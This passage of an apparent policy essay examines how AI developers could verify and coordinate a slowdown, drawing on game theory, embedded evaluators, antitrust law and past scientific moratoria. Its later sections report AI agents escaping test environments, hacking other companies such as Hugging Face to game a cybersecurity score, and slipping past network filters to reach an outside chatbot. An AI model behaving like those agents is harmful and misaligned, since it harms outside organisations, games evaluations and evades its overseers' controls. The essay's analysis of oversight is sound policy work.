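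With low trust, every possible outcome is a race to disaster. With medium trust, rational developers can stop together at once, but they can also race forever, because neither dares to go first. With high trust, it pays to go first if the other seems too likely to hold out, so rational developers will probably stop. The boundaries depend on the lag. In the dangerous example, they work out as follows:

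| Average lag | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 2 years | Below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17% | Above 17% |
| 1 year | Below 11.1% | None | Above 11.1% |
| 6 months | Below 7.9% | None | Above 7.9% |
| 1 month | Below 5.2% | None | Above 5.2% |

A developer whose trust is 8% can take part in a joint stop on an agreed date if the detection lag is four years. If the lag is two years, it can't, because it would rather keep running on that date and wait for proof that its rival has stopped. The proof will come soon enough that the developer loses little by waiting. With a six-month lag, stopping becomes possible again because a developer that goes first can expect a rational rival to notice and follow quickly. Better detection therefore makes stopping harder at first and easier later. If trust is below about 5%, even instant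 detection isn't enough.

These percentages are low because disaster is so close in the example. With a hazard of 0.6 and a two-year lag, the developers race forever unless trust exceeds 38%. High trust also doesn't stop a rival that really is the type that never stops. If trust is 50% and the lag is two years, the chance that two rational developers race forever is at most about 4%. But the chance that both are rational is only 25%, and in all other cases at least one of them keeps going until disaster strikes.

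If developers plan to stop together on a set date, somewhat better monitoring could tempt each to wait and see whether the others stop, so the agreement may also need penalties for stopping late. Having inspectors in place before the date would be better still. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarts for later work, but in a real pause developers could start again. A developer therefore loses less by stopping first, but someone has to keep checking that the others are still paused.

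### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who already works inside a company could notice a restarted training run within days, whereas METR's assessment took 11 weeks. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", which Amodei called the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models during training, follow decisions and speak to employees. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what the evaluators may see, how they report or who pays them.

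In October, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists computing power and training among the subjects too commercially sensitive to publish in full, although records of these would best show a slowdown.

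In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a second assessment of how well OpenAI monitors its models.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
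- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments is to check how fast OpenAI is developing AI, and the terms would also get in the way of such a check. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a developer secretly breaking a slowdown would be working on those models. The full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which doesn't help a rival. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

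Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September, but many safety researchers think the programme falls far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to start them. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

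These agreements let evaluators report what they were unable to do. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. During a slowdown, rivals could count a refusal against the developer.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's independence is also in doubt, since it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw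 from an audit.

The lack of secure access is the most serious of these problems for verifying a slowdown. An evaluator can report that a training run has restarted without having a supervisor's power to give orders. But a developer about to restart would have a strong reason to end the evaluator's access first. Developers could agree beforehand to treat cancelled access as a restart, which would remove most of the benefit of cancelling it.

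Even well-protected evaluators could see only what happens at companies that admit them. They might confirm that a known training run had stopped and that research agents were idle, but miss work at a partner company or in a data centre nobody had told them about.

### Reporting computing power

Records of computing power could help show whether developers have really slowed down, because training a frontier model takes many chips. If developers and data-centre owners both reported chip use, inspectors could look for chips that appeared in only one set of records.

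Such reports would miss progress that comes from better algorithms. A report on training compute alone could have missed Anthropic's acceleration, for example, since METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause it. Readers also can't tell from totals whether agents are doing AI research or working for customers, unless somebody checks how the developer labels them.

The technology for automatic checks isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that many international proposals depend on chips that meter their own use, or on cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Neither exists yet in a form that governments could rely on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers one possible component, a way to record what enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips without needing a processor that both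 sides trust. Inspectors would get raw evidence of how the chips were used, but would still have to work out whether that use broke an agreement.

### Agreements between states

Governments face the same problem and have less access. When asked about a pause, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether it would be wise, because China might not pause too.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. One option is to look for data centres in visible and infrared satellite images. These may reveal a large building that uses a lot of power, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find that out, a government would need inspectors on site or trustworthy records from the chips.

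Research is harder to observe than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check that nobody was doing research banned by an agreement. It notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors could watch a fairly small number of experts and machines. According to the paper, AI will probably automate much of this research. Inspectors could count the chips that automated researchers would need, but a secret project would involve fewer people who might report it.

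A pause also becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one ahead of the other. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. It has less to pick up as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. An agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

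But if computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In Gan's calculations, the agreement can last until month 25.5 if the countries do matching safety research and verify it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These dates depend on the model's assumptions, but in general a pause that freezes training while chip stocks grow will need more and more monitoring. Drafters should therefore either limit chips as well or plan to renegotiate within a year or two.

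### The antitrust obstacle

Even if American developers could verify a pause, the law might stop them from agreeing to one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement whatever the justification, including deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

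The risk depends on how the pause works. Felstead considers several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which developers pause after a model fails a safety test:

| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | One developer's failed test still restricts another's output |
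| The developers sign a formal agreement | High | They commit to limit supply, so a court may condemn it automatically |

The features that would make a slowdown credible also increase the legal risk, because commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating all help to prove that competitors made an agreement.

Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association tried to justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies. But a company's lawyers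 would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on when a pause would get the more flexible treatment. They have already opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked for protection for joint safety work. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, though, because federal enforcement policy doesn't bind them.

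Developers could also publish separate conditional pledges to pause. This would be closer to the low-risk version in the table, although a court might ask whether several matching pledges amounted to an agreement.

Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Most of the antitrust problem would then disappear, because developers would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. But Felstead considers this the least likely route in the near term, and opposes a general antitrust exemption because companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. Unlike guidance, a statute could also give evaluators a right of access that no developer could revoke.

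## What scientists' own moratoria achieved

Scientists have agreed several times to stop risky work before any law or inspector made them. They were usually unsure how great the danger was, and some had rivals who might carry on. Their record is a better guide to how experts behave under real pressure than experiments in which students play games for a few euros.

### Fission secrecy, 1939 to 1940

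In early 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Weart reconstructs what happened in *Scientists with a secret*, using letters, telegrams and interviews.

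On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his fission experiments but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

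Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish, and he and Szilard asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back their papers. A telegram to the French then set out a scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

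Joliot refused within about a week. He believed in open science, and his team needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing. They had heard that an American news service had already publicised the Washington group's work on neutrons. Szilard cabled that those were a different, harmless kind of neutron, but Joliot still chose to publish. The US government's 1945 history, in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that an American sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined. In both accounts, the French thought that Americans were already failing to keep to the pact.

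Better communication might have saved the plan, though Joliot would still have had his own reasons to publish. The Americans gave up and published their papers. In April, Joliot's team estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Szilard had argued for staying silent even if the French published. The Americans would then have read Joliot's results while he could not read theirs, so he would have had to stop publishing too. An AI developer that stops first has no such advantage, because it learns nothing extra and falls behind.

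The second attempt worked. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor, and that spring Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This secrecy may have mattered a great deal, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and tried to build a reactor with a rare form of hydrogen instead, which they never got enough of.

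Then in June two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection with bombs, published the first step towards making plutonium. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission. The government took no part. Authors could expect their papers to be published eventually with the original date, and APS News (2024) describes the 1946 letters that arranged for the withheld papers to appear.

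Physicists were far more willing to accept secrecy than in 1939 because Germany was conquering France. The plan also no longer depended on every author's judgement, because a few editors could stop a paper from appearing.

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission and noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He correctly inferred from their silence that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already sent home better evidence. An AI developer that goes quiet could be slowing down or, like the Americans, continuing its research in secret, and a worried rival will probably assume it is continuing.

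### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

By 1973 biologists could cut genes out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another. Nobody had seen this recombinant DNA cause harm. But the biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and colleagues worried about what would happen if it escaped the lab.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments until the hazards had been assessed. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the request covered work with animal tumour viruses and work that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the recombinant DNA technique, so some of the people best able to do the experiments had promised not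 to do them.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that nobody discovered a breach. Still, biologists had little reason to cheat, because they got credit for experiments by publishing them, and publication would have revealed the breach. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a better model without publishing how it made it.

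Scientists also knew they were waiting for the international meeting that Berg and colleagues had called for, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. About 150 scientists attended (134 according to Time), along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed to let most experiments resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier work required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

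The full pause lasted only about seven months, but the rules that replaced it lasted much longer. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines for the laboratories it supported. It relaxed them as experiments proved safer than people had feared. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy covering all biological hazards.

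Asilomar's critics have long complained that the scientists mostly left the public out and set aside questions about weapons and ethics. Those omissions probably made agreement easier. Organisers of an AI slowdown could not keep the agenda so narrow, because a slowdown would affect too many people outside the laboratories.

### Influenza research since 2012

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. A US advisory board at first wanted journals to leave out important details of the experiments.

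In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. It relied on trust within a small field, since no outside body checked the laboratories. It did not contain the knowledge, because the advisory board changed its mind and both teams published in full during the pause.

The researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013, saying that governments had had time to review their rules. Laboratories with American funding still had to wait for new US requirements, which followed in February, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The researchers had never set criteria for restarting, so the people who wanted to resume the work also judged when it was safe.

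The United States government began the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Officials could enforce the pause through grant records, but they had no power over laboratories that used private or foreign money. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such projects.

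In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, work that makes a disease agent more harmful in certain ways. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 120 days to write a detailed policy. They missed the deadline, and Reason (2025) criticised the delay at the time. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) dates the policy's release to 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

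The government stopped projects before properly defining what it was stopping. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Berg and colleagues avoided this problem by naming particular kinds of experiment.

The new rules are much stricter than a scientist's promise. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for work that could seriously harm society, for instance by helping a disease agent spread or evade vaccines. Researchers must state in writing whether their project might fall under the ban. An independent board reviews doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. A researcher who finds that a project now falls under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours.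 Breaking the rules can mean losing federal research money for up to five years.

But the line is unclear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology warns that the policy's broad categories will hold back work on future outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The policy also leaves privately funded research for later legislation. Institutions that take federal money must report such work every year, but those that take none are only encouraged to follow the rules.

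### Mirror life since 2024

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known organisms build their DNA from one form and their proteins from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Thirty-eight scientists warned in December 2024 that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that natural predators might be unable to attack it (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). It could then spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale.

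This warning came unusually early, when mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala, one of the group, had worked towards mirror cells herself, so she had research of her own to give up. Most of the group had at first doubted the danger. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, but wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs.

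Two of the scientists later wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against such research after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. But according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on potential misuse, and the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not started a moratorium immediately. The American policy of July 2026 goes further by treating the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which rules out federal money for it. 虎嗅网 reported that, as of September, no government had banned it by law.

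Scientists still disagree about which earlier step to forbid. Some would ban building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because it would bring a mirror cell much closer. Others want to use one to make drugs. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, argues in Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*) that the line should be well short of the final danger, so that a small breach does not put the world at risk. The biochemist David Perrin doubts the danger, because some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals and several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells.

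The restraint has lasted two years but has hardly been tested, because biologists give up very little by promising not to build mirror life while nobody can build it. A harder test will come when the work is cheap and fast, and a UN scientific board warned in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends openness and early talks with China, because secrecy would be unworkable and could provoke a race.

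### The 2023 letter on AI

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If that could not happen quickly, it wanted governments to impose a pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

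No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, unveiled his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

Only a handful of developers had to comply, so numbers were not the obstacle. The trouble was that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. In 1974 and 2012, leading people who could do the experiments had made the promise themselves. The 2023 signatories were mostly asking others to stop, and 30,000 of their names told Google nothing about what OpenAI would do. (The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 at least worked for the companies concerned.)

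The proposed limit was also hard to apply. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, and "more powerful" could refer to either of these or to test results. Rivals could not tell exactly where the limit was, let alone whether anyone had exceeded it.

Outsiders also could not have recognised a pause. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. The company may therefore have been doing part of what the letter asked, for ordinary business reasons, but rivals could not verify or rely on this.

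Finally, developers were supposed to use the six months to write shared safety rules with outside experts, but the letter set no date for a meeting like Asilomar and named no body to run one. Developers could not know whether the six months would become two years, as the 60-day pause in flu research had become a year.

The letter made many experts' worries public, and it may have helped persuade governments to take the subject seriously. Britain held the first international AI safety summit that November. But the letter failed to start a joint pause.

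### Were the successes simply easier?

Biologists may have succeeded because their communities were small, governments paid for the work and nobody stood to make much money. If so, their moratoria are weak evidence about companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The size of the community is the weakest part of the objection, because the frontier of AI has fewer independent decision-makers than flu research had in 2012. If each party independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them keep it is 77% with five parties but only 13% with 40. The smaller number therefore favors AI, as long as no outsider can catch up during the pause.

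Public funding matters much more. NIH could turn an informal agreement into lasting rules because laboratories needed its grants. No public body pays for most frontier AI development, and even the strict 2026 policy on dangerous biology doesn't cover privately funded research. An AI slowdown would need another source of leverage. The fission case suggests looking for one that a few people control, as journal editors controlled publication in 1940. Chip suppliers and owners of large data centres are the closest equivalent, although, unlike the editors, they earn money from the work they would have to restrict.

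The objection about profit is partly wrong historically. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. So some of the people who paused could already see a commercial future. But the pause covered only a few kinds of experiment and allowed most of the useful ones, so they could still pursue that future. Stopping the largest AI training runs, by contrast, would delay the industry's main product.

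Mirror life offers little to compete for. Adamala and colleagues found only limited benefits that scientists could not get by other means, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage. A biologist convinced of the danger has no reason to build a mirror bacterium, even if someone else does. Since evidence of the danger is enough to persuade biologists to stop, without assurance that rivals will stop too, the case tells us little about whether competitors can stop together.

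The fission physicists resemble AI developers much more closely. They competed for discoveries, some hoped for industrial profits, and they feared what a hostile government might do. Their first attempt failed in peacetime because one important team refused to join. The second succeeded once war had changed their motives and editors could enforce the agreement, but it covered only publication and only in one country. Their case strengthens the objection more than the biological cases weaken it.

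Slow detection of cheating would matter more in an AI moratorium because AI advances so quickly. If biologists had taken seven months to catch someone breaking their moratorium, they would have lost some credit for a discovery. At the current rate, the length of task that AI can complete would grow almost fourfold in that time, and a cheating developer could use the better models to speed up its own research.

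Developers could still copy the Berg letter's narrow scope by postponing one clearly described kind of training run until a meeting on a fixed date. The people who control those runs would sign in person. Each developer would give up far less than in a general pause, and rivals would have less to check, but this would not be enough to restrain a developer that expected to win by cheating.

The table compares all the attempts on the same measures:

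| Case | Signal | Who made it public | Who had to comply | How others could tell | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Possible chain reaction | Nobody; Szilard's group wrote privately | A few laboratories in four countries | By reading journals | Weeks | Joliot's refusal |
| Fission, 1940 | Progress towards reactors and plutonium | Nobody; Breit wrote to editors | American physicists, through their journals | By reading journals, but research continued in secret | Until after the war | Publication in 1946 |
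| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Planned experiments with unknown risks | Berg and ten colleagues | Laboratories with a new technique | Breaches would show when published | About seven months | Asilomar, then NIH rules |
| H5N1, 2012 | Virus that spread between ferrets | The researchers and a US advisory board | A small field; 39 researchers signed | Mostly trust | One year | The researchers' own decision |
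| US funding pause, 2014 | Laboratory accidents and virus experiments | US government | Researchers with federal money | Grant records | Three years | A new review process |
| US policy since 2025 | Fear of laboratory leaks, stronger after COVID-19 | White House | Researchers with federal money | Written statements and audits | Still in force | Has not ended |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Theoretical study of a future organism | 38 scientists | Anyone able to work towards it | Mostly trust, and some funders' rules | Two years so far | Has not ended |
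| AI letter, 2023 | GPT-4 and fear of a race | Future of Life Institute | A handful of developers | They could not | Never began | No leading developer joined |

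## What AI leaders' public statements changed in 2026

The 2023 letter failed partly because the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it. In 2026, several of them publicly called for a slowdown within hours of one another. If the main obstacle to a slowdown had been that developers didn't know their rivals were also worried, these statements should have led to joint action.

### From Davos to 12 September

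At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a slowdown if others joined. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. To get a better score on a cybersecurity test, they had broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

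A week later, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 of them have signed. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

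John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He was right that it helped, since after July everyone in the industry knew that senior people at rival companies thought a slowdown might become necessary. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

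The heads of the companies went further on 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times in US Eastern. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. He had signed the 2023 letter but had since stayed out of the industry's own calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Hassabis said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

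Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded publicly to Amodei's essay. This made the four leaders' statements close to common knowledge among them, because each could see what the others had said and knew that the others could see his statements too.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly behaved, could cause a catastrophe. He proposed three steps:

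1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify.

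Pacing in this plan does not mean halting training. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

But he also wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Together, these claims make the third step much more important than its place in the list suggests. If the American lead were six months, developers who used all of it would gain only half of the shorter delay he hopes for.

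ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. Only the speed limit would directly slow AI acceleration.

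### What the companies did next

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because of an incident in its own testing. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an agent in a test environment used a gap in the network filters to reach an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. On 25 September the company announced that it had paused training, evaluation and any internal use of its latest models that involved tools. ChatGPT and other public products kept running.

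OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and the safeguards added afterwards had proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger defences for resuming training.

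Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to 北京商报, Anthropic, which had disclosed escapes of its own, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

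The pauses were real sacrifices, but neither company made them conditional on what its rivals did. Each was fixing its own problems, and OpenAI restarted when it was satisfied with the repairs. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks, but they provide little evidence about whether it would join a longer slowdown.

The developers' main joint act was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September. (Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

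- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to have internal safety teams and outside auditors, and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal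 controls. None of these requirements limits how fast a company can train models.

AI developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Releases are a poor measure of pace, because a developer that has just slowed down may still have finished models to sell. But a rival looking for signs of restraint would not have found any in these releases.

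### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November, the day Britain proposed its Manchester Compact, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. He again rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

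Anthropic also imposed two limits on itself. It will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

If a developer finishes a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most about 15%, while a 90-day wait could almost double it. The real effect would be smaller because the developer would keep using the previous model for research. The six-week delay is more substantial than the 14-day one, since the length of task that AI can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks at the latest rate in METR's data.

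In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

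### What became common knowledge and what did not

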